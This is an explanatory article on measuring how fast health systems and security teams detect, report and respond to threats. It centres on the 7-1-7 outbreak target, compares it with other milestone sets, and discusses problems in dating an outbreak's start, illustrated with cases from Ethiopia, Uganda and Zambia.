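# Measuring Detection-to-Response Timeliness: the 7-1-7 Target, Related Metrics and Their Use for AI Crises

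## What the 7-1-7 target measures

The 7-1-7 target is a speed standard for the first weeks of a disease outbreak. A health system that meets it detects an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notifies the responsible public health authority within 1 day of detection, and completes a set of early response actions within 7 days of notification. It is the best-known example of a timeliness metric, meaning a measure of how long a system takes to notice a threat, tell the people responsible and act. Security teams time their handling of computer intrusions similarly. Data protection law sets deadlines for reporting breaches, and regulators have begun to write them for incidents involving AI systems. The 7-1-7 target has published definitions and has been used in the field for several years.

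### One outbreak, dated step by step

On 4 January 2025 a woman in Geze Gofa, a district in southern Ethiopia with about 105,000 people and no hospital, developed a headache, a rash and red eyes. She had recently visited a neighbouring district where measles was spreading, but her symptoms stayed mild and passed without treatment, and the family did not suspect measles. Then her three-year-old daughter fell ill. A health worker at the local health centre suspected measles, told the district health office the same day and referred the girl to hospital. The day after the girl came home, staff from the health centre searched the area and found five more suspected cases.

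*Evaluation of measles outbreak response in Geze Gofa district, South Ethiopia region* (Fekadu, Hassen and colleagues, 2026) dates the outbreak's detection to 15 January, when suspected cases reached five, the national threshold for declaring an outbreak. The district office notified the surrounding zone's emergency unit on 16 January.

The district's response team immediately began treating patients, giving out vitamin A, looking for further cases and sending blood samples to the national laboratory in Addis Ababa. But it delayed vaccination for the ten days the laboratory took to confirm measles. National guidelines allow vaccination to begin when cases have a clear epidemiological link. The last early response action came 11 days after notification, on about 27 January. The investigators eventually counted 39 cases and no deaths.

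Geze Gofa took 11 days to detect (target 7), 1 day to notify (target 1) and 11 days to respond (target 7).

### Milestones, actions and formulas

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, published working definitions alongside a study of 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Each event needs four milestones, or dated points in its history:

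- Emergence: for a disease not normally present in the area, the date on which the first patient, or the first case with a link to that patient, fell ill. Endemic diseases and non-infectious threats follow other rules.
- Detection: the date on which any source or any system first records the event.
- Notification: the date of the first report to a public health authority responsible for action.
- Completion of early response: the date by which responders have carried out every applicable action on a list of seven.

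The seven early response actions are:

1. Start an investigation, or deploy an investigation or response team.
2. Analyse the outbreak's burden, severity and risk factors, and make an initial risk assessment.
3. Obtain laboratory confirmation of the cause.
4. Start appropriate treatment and infection control in health facilities.
5. Start appropriate public health countermeasures, such as vaccination, in affected communities.
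6. Start risk communication and community engagement.
7. Establish a coordination mechanism.

"Completion" is a slightly misleading word because most of the items require only that work has begun. A vaccination campaign counts from its first day, and an outbreak can meet the final limit while it is still growing. The interval measures how soon the whole range of a response is under way. Laboratory confirmation is more demanding because it requires a result, which may depend on people the local team does not control. Samples from Geze Gofa took two days just to reach Addis Ababa, and the ten-day wait for a result would have exceeded the seven-day limit even if vaccination had started on the first day.

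Write t_0 for the date of emergence, t_d for detection, t_n for notification, and t_r1 to t_r7 for the dates of the seven actions. The target is then three conditions:

```
t_d − t_0 ≤ 7 days                   (detection)
t_n − t_d ≤ 1 day                    (notification)
max(t_r1, …, t_r7) − t_n ≤ 7 days    (early response)
```

The "max" is the latest of the seven dates, so one late action delays the whole response. An event meets the full target only if all three conditions hold, and time saved in one interval does not carry over to another. Suppose a clinic detects an outbreak on day 10, reports it that afternoon, and has every response action running by day 13. The event fails because detection took more than 7 days, even though the three limits add up to 15 days. Meeting the full target is therefore much harder than meeting any one limit. In the five-country study, 29 of 41 events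 met the notification limit and 11 met all three.

Detection and notification each end one interval and begin the next, so a judgement about either date moves time between intervals. In Geze Gofa, the health worker suspected measles and contacted the district when the girl first came in, at least five days before the search that found the other cases. If that contact counts as the first record of the event, detection took roughly 6 days and notification happened the same day, so both meet the target. The response then lengthens to about 17 days, and the total from first symptom to last action is still 23 days. Fekadu and colleagues had a defensible reason to date detection from the fifth case, since one sick child is not yet an outbreak under Ethiopian rules, but whether a target is met can depend heavily on the definition used.

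Where the measurement ends matters at least as much as where it starts. In Tanzania's 2023 outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, the first known patient fell ill on 27 February and the outbreak was detected 16 days later, on 15 March. Musyani, Mwakapasa and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of early warning, alert and response*, timed the last interval to the start of the response, when teams deployed, and recorded it as within one day of notification. Starting a response is a far easier test than completing all the applicable actions. Of the 41 events in the five-country study, 33 had some response action under way within a day of notification, but only 20 had completed all the applicable actions within seven days.

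Some events meet all three limits. In January 2024, 13 members of a refugee family fell ill with cholera within hours of reaching Elegu, on Uganda's border with South Sudan. Staff there had recently had cholera training, suspected the disease immediately and reported it the same day. Every part of the response was working by the fifth day. In *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, Ssemanda, Kibwika and colleagues (2024) recorded 1 day for detection, 1 for notification and 5 for response, counting a same-day step as 1 day, although subtracting the dates gives 0. They also note that the outbreak was small and produced no secondary cases, which may have made the limits easier to meet.

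### Capacity and performance

The target grew out of a complaint that governments and international bodies measured preparedness mainly by capacity rather than by performance in real outbreaks. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, they developed several assessment frameworks. The best known is the Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization (WHO) tool whose second edition scores a country from 1 to 5 on each of 49 indicators. Most of these describe capacity, such as whether a laboratory network exists, whether there are enough trained staff, and whether a reporting protocol is in place. Ethiopia would rightly get credit on such a score for having a national laboratory that can confirm measles, but the score would not show the ten days, which can be measured only by recording the dates of a real event.

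In *7-1-7*, a Viewpoint article in *The Lancet*, Frieden, Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed judging health systems by how fast they detect a threat and respond to it effectively, which they considered the best single measure of performance. Tom Frieden is a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and he and his co-authors worked with Resolve to Save Lives, a non-profit organisation. They argued that existing frameworks examined the parts of a health system separately and did badly on things that are hard to score, such as quick access to money, logistics, governance and leadership. They accepted that capacity scores were useful, but argued that the scores had not been enough to predict which countries would respond well to COVID-19.

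The 7-1-7 proposal added a target to the timeliness metrics that WHO already used in its reviews of past emergencies. Part of the case for a target was political. Frieden and colleagues thought that funders neglected preparedness partly because nobody could show them progress in simple terms. They pointed to the 90-90-90 goal for HIV, which, like 7-1-7, is easy for politicians to remember. Under that goal, 90% of infected people would know their status, 90% of those diagnosed would receive sustained treatment, and 90% of those treated would have undetectable levels of the virus.

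In the original 2021 wording, the one-day limit covered both reporting to the authorities and starting the investigation and response. By 2023 it covered only the report, and Bochner and colleagues tracked the first response action as a separate measure that did not affect whether an event met the target.

The five-country study partly tests this complaint. Officials listed 291 conditions that had slowed or sped up the handling of real events, and pairs of raters matched 248 of them to indicators in the Joint External Evaluation. Forty had no counterpart, including access to conflict zones, mobile network coverage and public trust in the health system. The older tool therefore covers mostly the right things, and its weakness seems to lie more in the scoring. Of the 208 conditions that raters could tie to a specific score, 169 corresponded to a 4 or a 5. A country with middling scores may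 have a laboratory, a reporting line and an emergency plan, and still be slow. Two of the raters were among the people who had proposed 7-1-7, which is a reason for some caution, but the result is more favorable to the older tool than one might expect from its critics.

It makes sense to use the two kinds of measurement together, since a list of capacities helps to explain a delay that the dates reveal. Three WHO officials, Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong (2023), in *7-1-7*, likewise described the target as complementary to the reviews that WHO already ran during and after emergencies. As Bochner and colleagues acknowledge, the target does not cover the prevention of outbreaks, the development and production of vaccines and drugs, or the long, large-scale response that follows when early containment fails.

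### Earlier timeliness measures

Researchers had been timing outbreaks for at least a decade before the *Lancet* article. Chan, Brewer and Madoff, in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), studied how long outbreaks ran before anyone discovered them, and Kluberg and colleagues extended that work to 2014 in a 2016 follow-up. Smolinski, Crawley and Olsen, in *Finding Outbreaks Faster* (2017), described how a country could use dated milestones to track its own progress. This literature supplied the intervals to measure but no simple targets for them. Bochner and colleagues searched it in 2022, found 409 articles on the timeliness of outbreak detection and response, and concluded that results could not be compared or pooled across studies because there were no standard definitions.

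The three-number format has a precedent in China's 1-3-7 rule for malaria. Health workers had 1 day to report a case, 3 days to confirm and investigate it, including where the patient was infected, and 7 days to investigate the surrounding area and act against further transmission. An August 2026 article on Devpolicy, a development policy blog, notes the resemblance and credits 1-3-7 with helping China win WHO certification as malaria-free in 2021. The 1-3-7 clock starts when a clinic diagnoses a known disease, so it excludes the days a patient spends ill and undiagnosed. 7-1-7 includes those days in its first interval, whose dates are often the hardest to establish.

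### Who uses the target

Resolve to Save Lives tested the target with a handful of governments and in 2023 helped set up the 7-1-7 Alliance, which it hosts, to spread its use. According to the Alliance, WHO has since included the target in its Fourteenth General Programme of Work (its plan for 2025–2028) and in its framework for national emergency alert and response. Buissonnière and Guillén (2025) report in *Real-time learning, real-world impact* that the World Bank and the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in lower-income countries, have also integrated the target into their frameworks. According to the Alliance's *Get Started* page, many large funding programmes now include it in the frameworks they use to judge results, which gives governments a financial interest in the numbers they report.

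Estimates of how many countries use 7-1-7 vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The most careful figures come from a February 2025 review by Buissonnière and Guillén, which sorted countries by stage. Seven were planning to adopt the target, five were adopting it, seven were using it, though sometimes intermittently, and three were using it routinely in close to real time. More than 40 others had expressed interest. The review's headline figure is 29 countries "at various stages", but these four stages add up to only 22, and only ten countries were definitely running assessments. Buissonnière also co-wrote the 2021 proposal for the target, so the review is unlikely to be biased against it. Devpolicy's statement that more than 90 countries were using or piloting the approach by 2024–25 is very hard to reconcile with the review's figures.

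The 2026 figures are larger and more loosely defined. Resolve to Save Lives' *Epidemics That Didn't Happen*, an annual collection of case studies, put the Alliance's reach that year at nearly 90 countries, a figure that counts contacts and members more than users. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) claimed in August that half the world's countries had adopted the target or were moving toward it. Two web pages give undated figures that disagree. The 7-1-7 Alliance describes nearly half of all countries as "considering, planning or actively using" the target, while Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target* puts the share using it or moving toward using it at one in four. None of these figures distinguishes ministries that record the dates for every outbreak from those that have only attended a presentation on the target.

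Regular use of the target is also mostly at the national level. In the 2025 review, most countries applied the target to outbreaks in which the central government was directly involved, and none applied it consistently both nationally and in all its regions or districts.

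## Choosing the milestones

A timeliness metric can reveal a delay only if the delay falls between two of its milestones. 7-1-7 has no separate milestone for a first suspicion, so the days between the Geze Gofa health worker's suspicion of measles and the search that followed are counted only as part of a longer interval. Other sets of milestones divide an outbreak differently and so reveal different delays.

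### Three sets for disease outbreaks

In 2019 a group of experts proposed 11 milestones for outbreaks that involve some combination of people, animals, plants and the environment. They called these the One Health timeliness metrics, after the idea that the health of all four is connected. The list starts before the outbreak, with a predictive alert (such as a warning that floods may bring cholera) and any preventive response to it. It ends with an after-action review that the agencies involved hold together. A third set, based on the surveillance strategy of countries in WHO's African Region, is narrower but breaks laboratory work into steps.

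| Stage | 7-1-7 | One Health metrics | African Region set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outbreak | None | Predictive alert; preventive response | None |
| Start | First patient falls ill | Earliest linked illness or death | First patient falls ill, or an unusual cluster appears |
| Detection | Any source first records the event | Someone observes or suspects the disease in people or animals | First case arrives at a health facility |
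| Notification | First report to the responsible authority | Report to the relevant authorities | Report to the district health team |
| Investigation | Among the seven early response actions | Verification; diagnostic confirmation | Sample taken; sample received; result reported |
| Response | Last of the seven actions | An intervention begins | First concrete action that national guidance recommends |
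| Public communication | Among the seven actions | Official release of information | None |
| After the response | None | End of outbreak; after-action review | None |

The One Health milestones need not happen in this order. Uganda suspended public gatherings and quarantined travellers three days before it found its first case of COVID-19.

In *How feasible or useful are timeliness metrics*, Fieldhouse, Nakiire and colleagues (2024) searched official reports on 82 Ugandan outbreaks from 2018 to 2022 for all 11 dates. They found a detection date for 94% of the outbreaks, a notification date for 70% and a start date for 65%. The reports rarely gave dates for the milestones that set the One Health list apart. Nine dated a predictive alert, two a preventive response and one an after-action review. Yet the researchers thought that about 65 of the outbreaks could in theory have had an alert, because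 diseases such as cholera and anthrax are linked to the weather. These shares probably overstate how complete the records are, since another 47 eligible outbreaks lacked complete documentation.

A milestone with no recorded dates can still be informative. Fieldhouse and colleagues attribute the missing alerts and preventive responses to a lack of public health action, which better record-keeping would not fix. A ministry that used only 7-1-7 could meet its targets every year and never discover that it ignored forecasts. But nobody can calculate an interval from a missing date, and some recorded dates mean little. One Ugandan official said that the recorded end of an outbreak was an end "for logistic reasons", since the disease might still be circulating in the field.

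*An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* (Fieldhouse, Nakiire and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same records without COVID-19. The medians were 3 days from start to detection, 2 days from detection to notification and 57 days from detection to the end of the outbreak. Most of a typical outbreak in this group therefore happens after the 15 days that 7-1-7 allows. Covering only the early period is reasonable for a target aimed at early containment, but it means that 7-1-7 results cannot show whether faster detection, notification and early response lead to shorter outbreaks.

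### The African Region study

*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, November 2026) gives results for 83 outbreaks that countries in the African Region reported for 2024. Measles, mpox and cholera made up more than 60% of the outbreaks.

| Interval | Threshold | Outbreaks that met it |
|---|---|---|
| First illness to arrival at a health facility ("detection") | Under 3 days | 33 of 83 (39.8%) |
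| Arrival to report ("notification") | 1 day | 61 of 83 (73.5%) |
| Detection to sample collection | 2 days | 78 of 82 (95.1%) |
| Collection to receipt at the laboratory | 2 days | 63 of 82 (76.8%) |
| Receipt to result | 1 day | 39 of 82 (47.6%) |
| Collection to result | 7 days | 60 of 82 (73.2%) |
| Notification to start of response | 2 days | 48 of 82 (58.5%) |

The 40% figure for detection is based on an interval that ends when the first case reaches a health facility, whether or not anyone there suspects an outbreak. It therefore mostly measures how quickly sick people seek and reach care. If staff then take a week to recognise the disease, that week counts as slow notification. The threshold is also strict. Roughly three-quarters of the outbreaks would have met a 7-day limit for this interval.

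The set's main advantage is its laboratory milestones, whereas 7-1-7 records laboratory confirmation as one date among seven. Here, staff nearly always took samples promptly, and most samples reached the laboratory within two days, but fewer than half of the results came back within a day of arrival. A ministry with these figures would know to look for delays in its laboratories before buying more vehicles to carry samples.

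The researchers had no dates for reports to district health teams, so they used the dates on which national authorities heard instead. This weakens the headline results for notification and response. Districts normally learn of an outbreak first, so the substitution tends to make notification look slower than it was. It also tends to make the response look faster, because the response time is counted from a later date. Moussana and colleagues think the effect on notification was small, since most outbreaks met the limit anyway. That argument does not apply to the response figure of 58.5%, which may be too high. Ministries also filled in the questionnaires themselves, and nobody outside them systematically checked the answers.

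Fieldhouse and colleagues note that WHO's regional office for Africa formally adopted the 7-1-7 indicators in its strategy for 2022–2030. However, the 2026 study by staff at that office used different milestones and limits, so "detection" in a report from the region could mean either of two dates.

### One outbreak, two verdicts

Consider an invented outbreak of a disease that is new to a district, under national rules that count a single case as an outbreak.

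- Day 0: a farmer falls ill.
- Day 2: he reaches a clinic, where staff treat him for malaria.
- Day 10: a nurse sees a third patient with the same symptoms, suspects the real disease, writes it in the register and phones the district health office.
- Day 11: a district team arrives and starts isolating and treating patients.
- Day 20: vaccination begins, which is the last of the seven early response actions.

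| Interval | African Region set | 7-1-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Day 0 to day 2: 2 days, met | Day 0 to day 10: 10 days, missed |
| Notification | Day 2 to day 10: 8 days, missed | Day 10 to day 10: 0 days, met |
| Response | Day 10 to day 11: 1 day, met | Day 10 to day 20: 10 days, missed |

The verdict on every interval reverses, although the dates are identical. A manager who read the African Region scores would conclude that the clinic was slow to report and might spend money on phones and reporting forms. The 7-1-7 scores point to slow recognition and a delay in the later response. In this case 7-1-7 gives the better diagnosis, because the nurse phoned as soon as she suspected anything.

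The African Region set would be more useful if the farmer had lived far from any clinic and taken nine days to reach one, where the nurse recognised the disease the next day. The 7-1-7 results would not change, but the African Region set would show a 9-day detection interval and prompt notification, which correctly places the delay before the clinic. A health system that suspects delays both before and after patients reach a clinic should record the dates of arrival and first suspicion, which requires one extra entry in a register.

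The end of the response interval needs to be defined with the same care, because even specialists describe it inconsistently. In 2024, Fieldhouse and colleagues described the last 7 days of 7-1-7 as the time to complete the initial response, but in 2025 as the time to initiate one. In the invented outbreak, the interval is 1 day if it ends when the response starts and 10 days if it ends when the initial response is complete.

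### Clocks in computer security

Security teams face the same choices, made harder because intruders usually try to hide. Their oldest measure is dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a system before anyone detects them. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, publishes widely cited figures. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for intrusions the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 416 days about 15 years ago, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

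Better monitoring explains part of the long fall in dwell time. Ransomware explains another part, because criminals have to reveal themselves to demand a ransom. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers informed the victim 44% of the time, and their message counts as detection. Dwell time can therefore fall because more criminals use ransomware, even if defences have not improved.

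The figures also depend on who found the intrusion. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim's own staff or tools found the first evidence in 52%, an outside party found it in 34%, and the attacker announced the intrusion in 14%. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives a dwell time of about 9 days for intrusions that victims found themselves and a median of 25 days for those they learned of from outside.

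Outsiders report intrusions later partly because they see different cases. If a company catches an intruder in the first week, outsiders don't get the chance to report it. The cases left are mostly ones that the company's own monitoring missed, and these are likely to include the stealthiest intruders. Espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days, as did cases of North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies. An outsider also has to come across some trace of the intrusion, such as stolen data, work out whose it is and contact the owner.

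Because of this selection, the external median can rise while security improves. As a company gets better at catching easy intrusions, the ones left for outsiders to find are harder. Something like this may have happened in 2025, when the share of intrusions found internally rose from 43% to 52% and the external median rose from 11 days to 25, though Mandiant attributes the overall rise in dwell time largely to espionage and the North Korean cases. The external median also depends heavily on whether "external" includes ransom notes, which tend to arrive early and would pull it down. Anyone who reports dwell time should give separate figures for intrusions first revealed by victims, outsiders and attackers.

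For their own work, security teams often use mean time to detect (MTTD), the average time from the start of an incident to its detection, and MTTR, whose last letter causes endless trouble. It can stand for respond, recover, resolve, repair or remediate. "Respond" may end with the first action against the intruder, "recover" with the return of normal service, and "resolve" with the removal of the underlying cause. (Averages also have statistical weaknesses, whichever word one picks.)

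An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit run by volunteers, shows how far apart these readings can be. In September 2026 attackers broke into its ticketing system and, by DIVD's account, AI agents ran the rest of the attack. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion and 19 hours to mount its first response (its time to respond). Containing the attack took another 9 hours, so its time to contain was about 28 hours. Some of that time was spent getting volunteers together in person, which a company with a staffed security centre would not need to do.

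Breakout time is the time an intruder needs to get from the first machine they compromise to another on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the metric in 2018, when the average was 1 hour 58 minutes. In its 2026 report, the average for criminal groups was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Both milestones are actions by the attacker, so breakout time indicates how long defenders have to respond but does not measure how long they took.

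Under CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule, defenders should detect an intrusion within 1 minute, investigate it within 10 and contain it within 60. Columbus gives the last milestone as "remediate" instead, which can mean cleaning and repairing the affected machines as well as cutting the intruder off. The average breakout time is 29 minutes, so a team that took the full 11 minutes to detect and investigate would have 18 minutes left before the average intruder spread to other machines. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's operations against attackers, now calls the rule "kind of dead".

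A change in how attackers work can also change what a milestone measures. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group, which used to sell access on underground markets, now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in.

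### The missing decision

DIVD's 19 hours included the time its team spent developing a containment plan. Someone must have decided on that plan, but the published times do not show when. None of the disease metrics includes the time of this decision either. They all go directly from notification to action.

One official whom Fieldhouse and colleagues interviewed in Uganda would date the response from the time the health authorities "say yes" to it. Another pointed out that a team planning to leave tomorrow "cannot leave without resources and the process to receive the money". Approval and departure may be days apart, and a single response date does not show which was late. The Geze Gofa record has a similar gap. Its dates would be the same whether officials considered vaccinating before the laboratory result and chose to wait, or nobody raised the question.

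Four milestones between notification and response would separate these possibilities:

- Receipt: the warning arrives at the contact point of the body with authority to decide. The record is an automatic timestamp or an entry in a duty log. The date should be that of arrival, because a body that left a message unread for three days would otherwise appear to have lost no time.
- Convening: enough of the people who can make the decision first meet or join a call about the warning. The record is an attendance list or call log. Where one duty officer can decide alone, it is the time at which that officer opens the case.
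- Decision: the body chooses to act, to wait or to dismiss the warning. The record is a log entry with a time, a name and a reason. A decision to wait also needs a date or condition for looking again, since without one it is hard to tell from having made no decision.
- Start of action: the first step that the decision ordered is under way. The record is a dispatch order, a system log or the first vaccination. If the body decided to wait or to dismiss the warning, this field stays blank.

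With t_n for notification as before, and t_rec, t_con, t_dec and t_act for the four new milestones, the delay between notification and action splits into four parts:

```
t_act − t_n = (t_rec − t_n)       forwarding
            + (t_con − t_rec)     waiting to meet
            + (t_dec − t_con)     deliberation
            + (t_act − t_dec)     carrying out the decision

warning-to-decision interval = t_dec − t_rec
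```

The warning-to-decision interval starts when a responsible body receives a warning and ends with its recorded decision to act, wait or dismiss. It covers the second and third parts, which are the body's responsibility. It excludes others' delays in forwarding the warning and any delays in delivery after the decision.

In the invented outbreak, the 7-1-7 response interval was 10 days and ended with vaccination. Suppose that only a committee at the health ministry can release vaccine. The district's report takes 1 day to reach the committee, arriving on day 11. The committee first meets on day 15 and approves vaccination that afternoon. The doses take 5 days to arrive, and vaccination starts on day 20. The warning-to-decision interval is 4 days, nearly all of it spent waiting for the meeting. Better evidence or clearer criteria would have saved a few hours of discussion at most, whereas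 a rule that the committee must meet within a day of any warning would have saved about three days.

One warning may lead to separate decisions about vaccination, travel and public statements, and each needs its own entry. Responders often begin work under standing orders, as the Geze Gofa team did when it started treating patients at once. In these cases someone made the decision in advance, so the log should mark the action as pre-authorised. An entry of zero would wrongly suggest that the committee decided quickly. The extra entries also take effort during an emergency. In Uganda, 30% of the reports mentioned a response without dating it. The new milestones are more likely to be recorded if their dates come from records that the work already produces, such as call logs and dispatch orders.

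Another advantage of the warning-to-decision interval is that a body can calculate it for false alarms and for threats that never materialised, which for rare disasters may be nearly all the data it has. 7-1-7 datasets and dwell-time medians omit these warnings because they include only confirmed outbreaks or intrusions. The nearest existing equivalent is the One Health interval from predictive alert to preventive response. The Ugandan reports contained nine alerts with dates and eight more with neither a date nor a preventive action, and it is unclear from the study whether anyone considered those eight warnings.

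## Deciding when the clock starts

Most milestones are actions that leave a dated record, such as a nurse writing in a register or an officer answering a call. Time zero, the moment from which the first interval runs, usually leaves no such record. An earthquake begins at a known minute, but in a district where malaria is always present, cases climb from a normal level to an abnormal one over several weeks, and no single case is the outbreak's first. Somebody has to choose a rule for dating the start, so the length of the first interval depends on that rule as well as on how quickly anyone noticed the event.

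### The three emergence rules

In 7-1-7, time zero is the date of emergence. Bochner and colleagues give three rules for it:

- Endemic diseases, which are always present in the area: the date on which cases rise above their baseline by an amount that officials fixed beforehand.
- Non-endemic diseases: the date of the first illness linked to the outbreak.
- Other events: the date on which the threat first met the country's criteria for a reportable event.

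The systematic review *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* used the split between endemic and non-endemic diseases before the 7-1-7 target existed.

An invented malaria outbreak in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *FAQ* (2023) illustrates the endemic rule. The alert threshold is 50 suspected cases in a district in one week. Investigators find 25 cases in clinic records for the week ending 9 April, then 37, 78 and 152 in the next three weeks. The date of emergence is 23 April, the last day of the first week above the threshold. Surveillance staff detect the outbreak on 2 May, 9 days later, which misses the 7-day limit.

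With a threshold of 100 cases, the clock would have started on 30 April and the same staff would have taken 2 days. A higher threshold therefore improves the score but, in practice, delays the alarm. To limit this effect, the Alliance recommends using the first threshold that should trigger an investigation under national guidelines. Weekly counting also shortens the measured interval slightly. If the 78 cases came at a steady pace, the fiftieth occurred on about 21 April, two days before the official start.

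Under the endemic rule, detection can come before emergence. If a nurse noticed the rise and recorded it on 20 April, three days before the official emergence date, the formula would give −3 days. In that case, it makes sense to count the target as met and keep the negative number, since it suggests that the threshold is too high.

The non-endemic rule is much stricter because it counts the whole undetected period from the first illness. In Geze Gofa, 11 days passed between the first measles patient's illness and the national threshold of five suspected cases. If the investigators had treated measles as endemic and started the clock at that threshold, the interval would have been 0 days.

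Results under the third rule depend on how a country words its reporting criteria. Suppose food poisoning becomes reportable at five linked cases. Contaminated flour makes its first victim ill on 1 March and its fifth on 20 March, and an inspector records the event on 23 March. Detection took 3 days under the third rule, but 22 days counted from the first illness. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* (2024) states the third rule, but its example of a contaminated food product starts the clock at the earliest symptoms, so two careful analysts could follow the guide and disagree by weeks. The Alliance's current *Frequently Asked Questions* page recommends the target only for infectious diseases, although people have used it for other events.

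Each country decides which diseases it treats as endemic, so differences in detection time between diseases or countries may partly reflect different rules for starting the clock. Bochner and colleagues found a median detection time of 38 days for diseases spread by insects and other carriers, against 6 days for viral haemorrhagic fevers. Part of that gap is probably real, but the slower group, which included dengue and chikungunya, had only five events, and the clock may not have started under the same rule for all of them.

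### Choosing a threshold

A rise "above baseline" can be calculated in different ways. Brady, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Dengue disease outbreak definitions are implicitly variable*, tested the outbreak definitions in use on monthly dengue counts from Brazil's 27 states. A typical definition includes an expected number of cases, calculated from past years, and a rule for how far the count must exceed it.

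The researchers took four ways of calculating the expected number. For each, they varied whether to use five past years or all of them, whether to leave out past outbreak years, whether the limit was one or two standard deviations above the mean, and whether the count had to exceed the limit for one, two or three months. This produced 96 definitions. Six more used a fixed rate of 100 or 300 cases per 100,000 people, for a total of 102.

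They then compared the start dates that all 102 definitions gave for three outbreaks in different parts of the country. The dates differed by as much as seven or eight months, and most of them varied by up to four. Some of this spread is expected, because a definition that requires three months of high counts is met two months later than one that requires a single month. Even so, a 7-day detection target means very little if reasonable people can date the start of an outbreak to either March or July.

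Using one definition everywhere would remove the disagreement about dates, but detection times could still be hard to compare. When Brady and colleagues applied each definition to all the states, none identified outbreaks of consistent size and length. A limit based on past variation may work well in a region with rare, large epidemics and badly in one where dengue circulates all year. A detection time of 10 days could therefore refer to a minor seasonal rise in one state and a serious epidemic in another.

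Someone also has to check the threshold. *Delayed outbreak detection* (Bulage, Kadobera and colleagues, 2022), a teaching case for field epidemiologists, describes a May when 83 of Uganda's 120 districts had more malaria than the upper limit of their normal range. Across all districts, cases had been over the limit for six months on average, and nobody had raised an alarm, even though the country had a reporting strategy and an electronic database.

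It is unclear which interval those six months belong to. In its 2023 FAQ, the 7-1-7 Alliance counts an outbreak as detected on the date the surveillance database shows that cases have passed the threshold, even if no analyst notices until later, and treats the analyst's delay as slow notification. The Alliance's 2024 guide instead dates detection from the day a district adds up the figures and records that they exceed the threshold. Under the FAQ, Uganda may have detected its malaria outbreak promptly and then failed to notify anyone for six months, while under the guide it had not yet detected the outbreak. The guide's definition is better for a slow hazard, because a hazard has hardly been detected if nobody has compared the figures with the threshold.

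Zambia's threshold for some diseases was vaguer, just an "unusual increase". Resolve to Save Lives' *A new alert system is allowing Zambia to find outbreaks faster* (2026) describes its replacement. An alert goes out when cases double over two consecutive weeks or rise one and a half times over three. For Ebola, anthrax and yellow fever, one suspected case is enough. Software checks the weekly figures, so the comparison no longer depends on a person making it, and alerts both the national public health institute and the district.

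From January to November 2025, the system produced 546 alerts in 26 districts and helped staff find 232 events that they investigated and acted on. Many alerts therefore led to no such event, which is tolerable if an alert takes little effort to check. Resolve to Save Lives supported the project and credits it with faster detection, but the article gives no detection times for districts with or without the system.

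The project grew partly out of a severe cholera outbreak in 2023. When Zambian officials reviewed the outbreak using 7-1-7, they found that an unusual rise in non-bloody diarrhoea, a known sign of possible cholera, had come first. If the outbreak started with that rise, the detection interval begins earlier than if it started with the first patient known to have cholera. A country needs to decide in advance whether such indirect signs count as emergence or only as evidence that staff could have used.

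### When the start date moves backwards

On 17 September 2022, Uganda's emergency operations centre learned of a man in Mubende district with a high fever and bleeding. A laboratory confirmed Sudan virus, which causes a form of Ebola, on 19 September, and the government declared an outbreak the next day. According to an early account, *Sudan virus disease outbreak in Uganda*, the man had visited two health facilities between 11 and 15 September. If investigators had looked no further than this patient, the clock would have started when he fell ill, probably not long before 11 September, and detection would have taken close to the 7-day limit.

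Local leaders reported that six people who probably had Ebola had died in the community since 13 August. Kiggundu, Ario and colleagues (2022), in *Outbreak of Ebola Virus Disease Caused by Sudan ebolavirus*, date the first probable case's symptoms to 8 August, which makes the detection interval 40 days. Lamorde (2023), in *Introduction to 7-1-7*, a presentation for the 7-1-7 Alliance, puts emergence at 5 August, which gives 43 days, although the slide shows 46. Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues (2026), in *The geography of waiting*, also get about 43 days, but they count from 8 August to the declaration on 20 September.

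The Alliance's guide says to expect such revisions, since investigators often do not know the date of emergence when they first detect an event. But nearly all the revisions lengthen the interval, because the date of detection comes from a record and rarely changes, while a search for earlier cases can only leave the start date unchanged or move it earlier.

Two districts with identical outbreaks could report very different detection times. Officials in one might stop at the patient in the hospital and record about a week, while officials in the other interview families, find the August deaths and record 40 days. The second district investigated better and learned that deaths in the community were going unreported, but a funder who compared the two numbers would reward the first. Similarly, a ministry that improves its investigations could see its detection times worsen for a year or two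 while its surveillance gets better. An official who wants a good score can also deliberately choose a late start. Each emergence date should therefore carry a note of how investigators established it and how far back they searched.

Ugwu and colleagues compare delays in four Ebola and Marburg outbreaks, but they do not measure every delay between the same events. For three outbreaks, they count from the start of the first known patient's symptoms to the official declaration. For the West African epidemic, they count 85 days from the first known patient's death to the notification of WHO, which excludes the time the patient was ill. The West African epidemic had the longest delay and was the largest of the four outbreaks, though the researchers stress that four cases are too few to establish a relationship.

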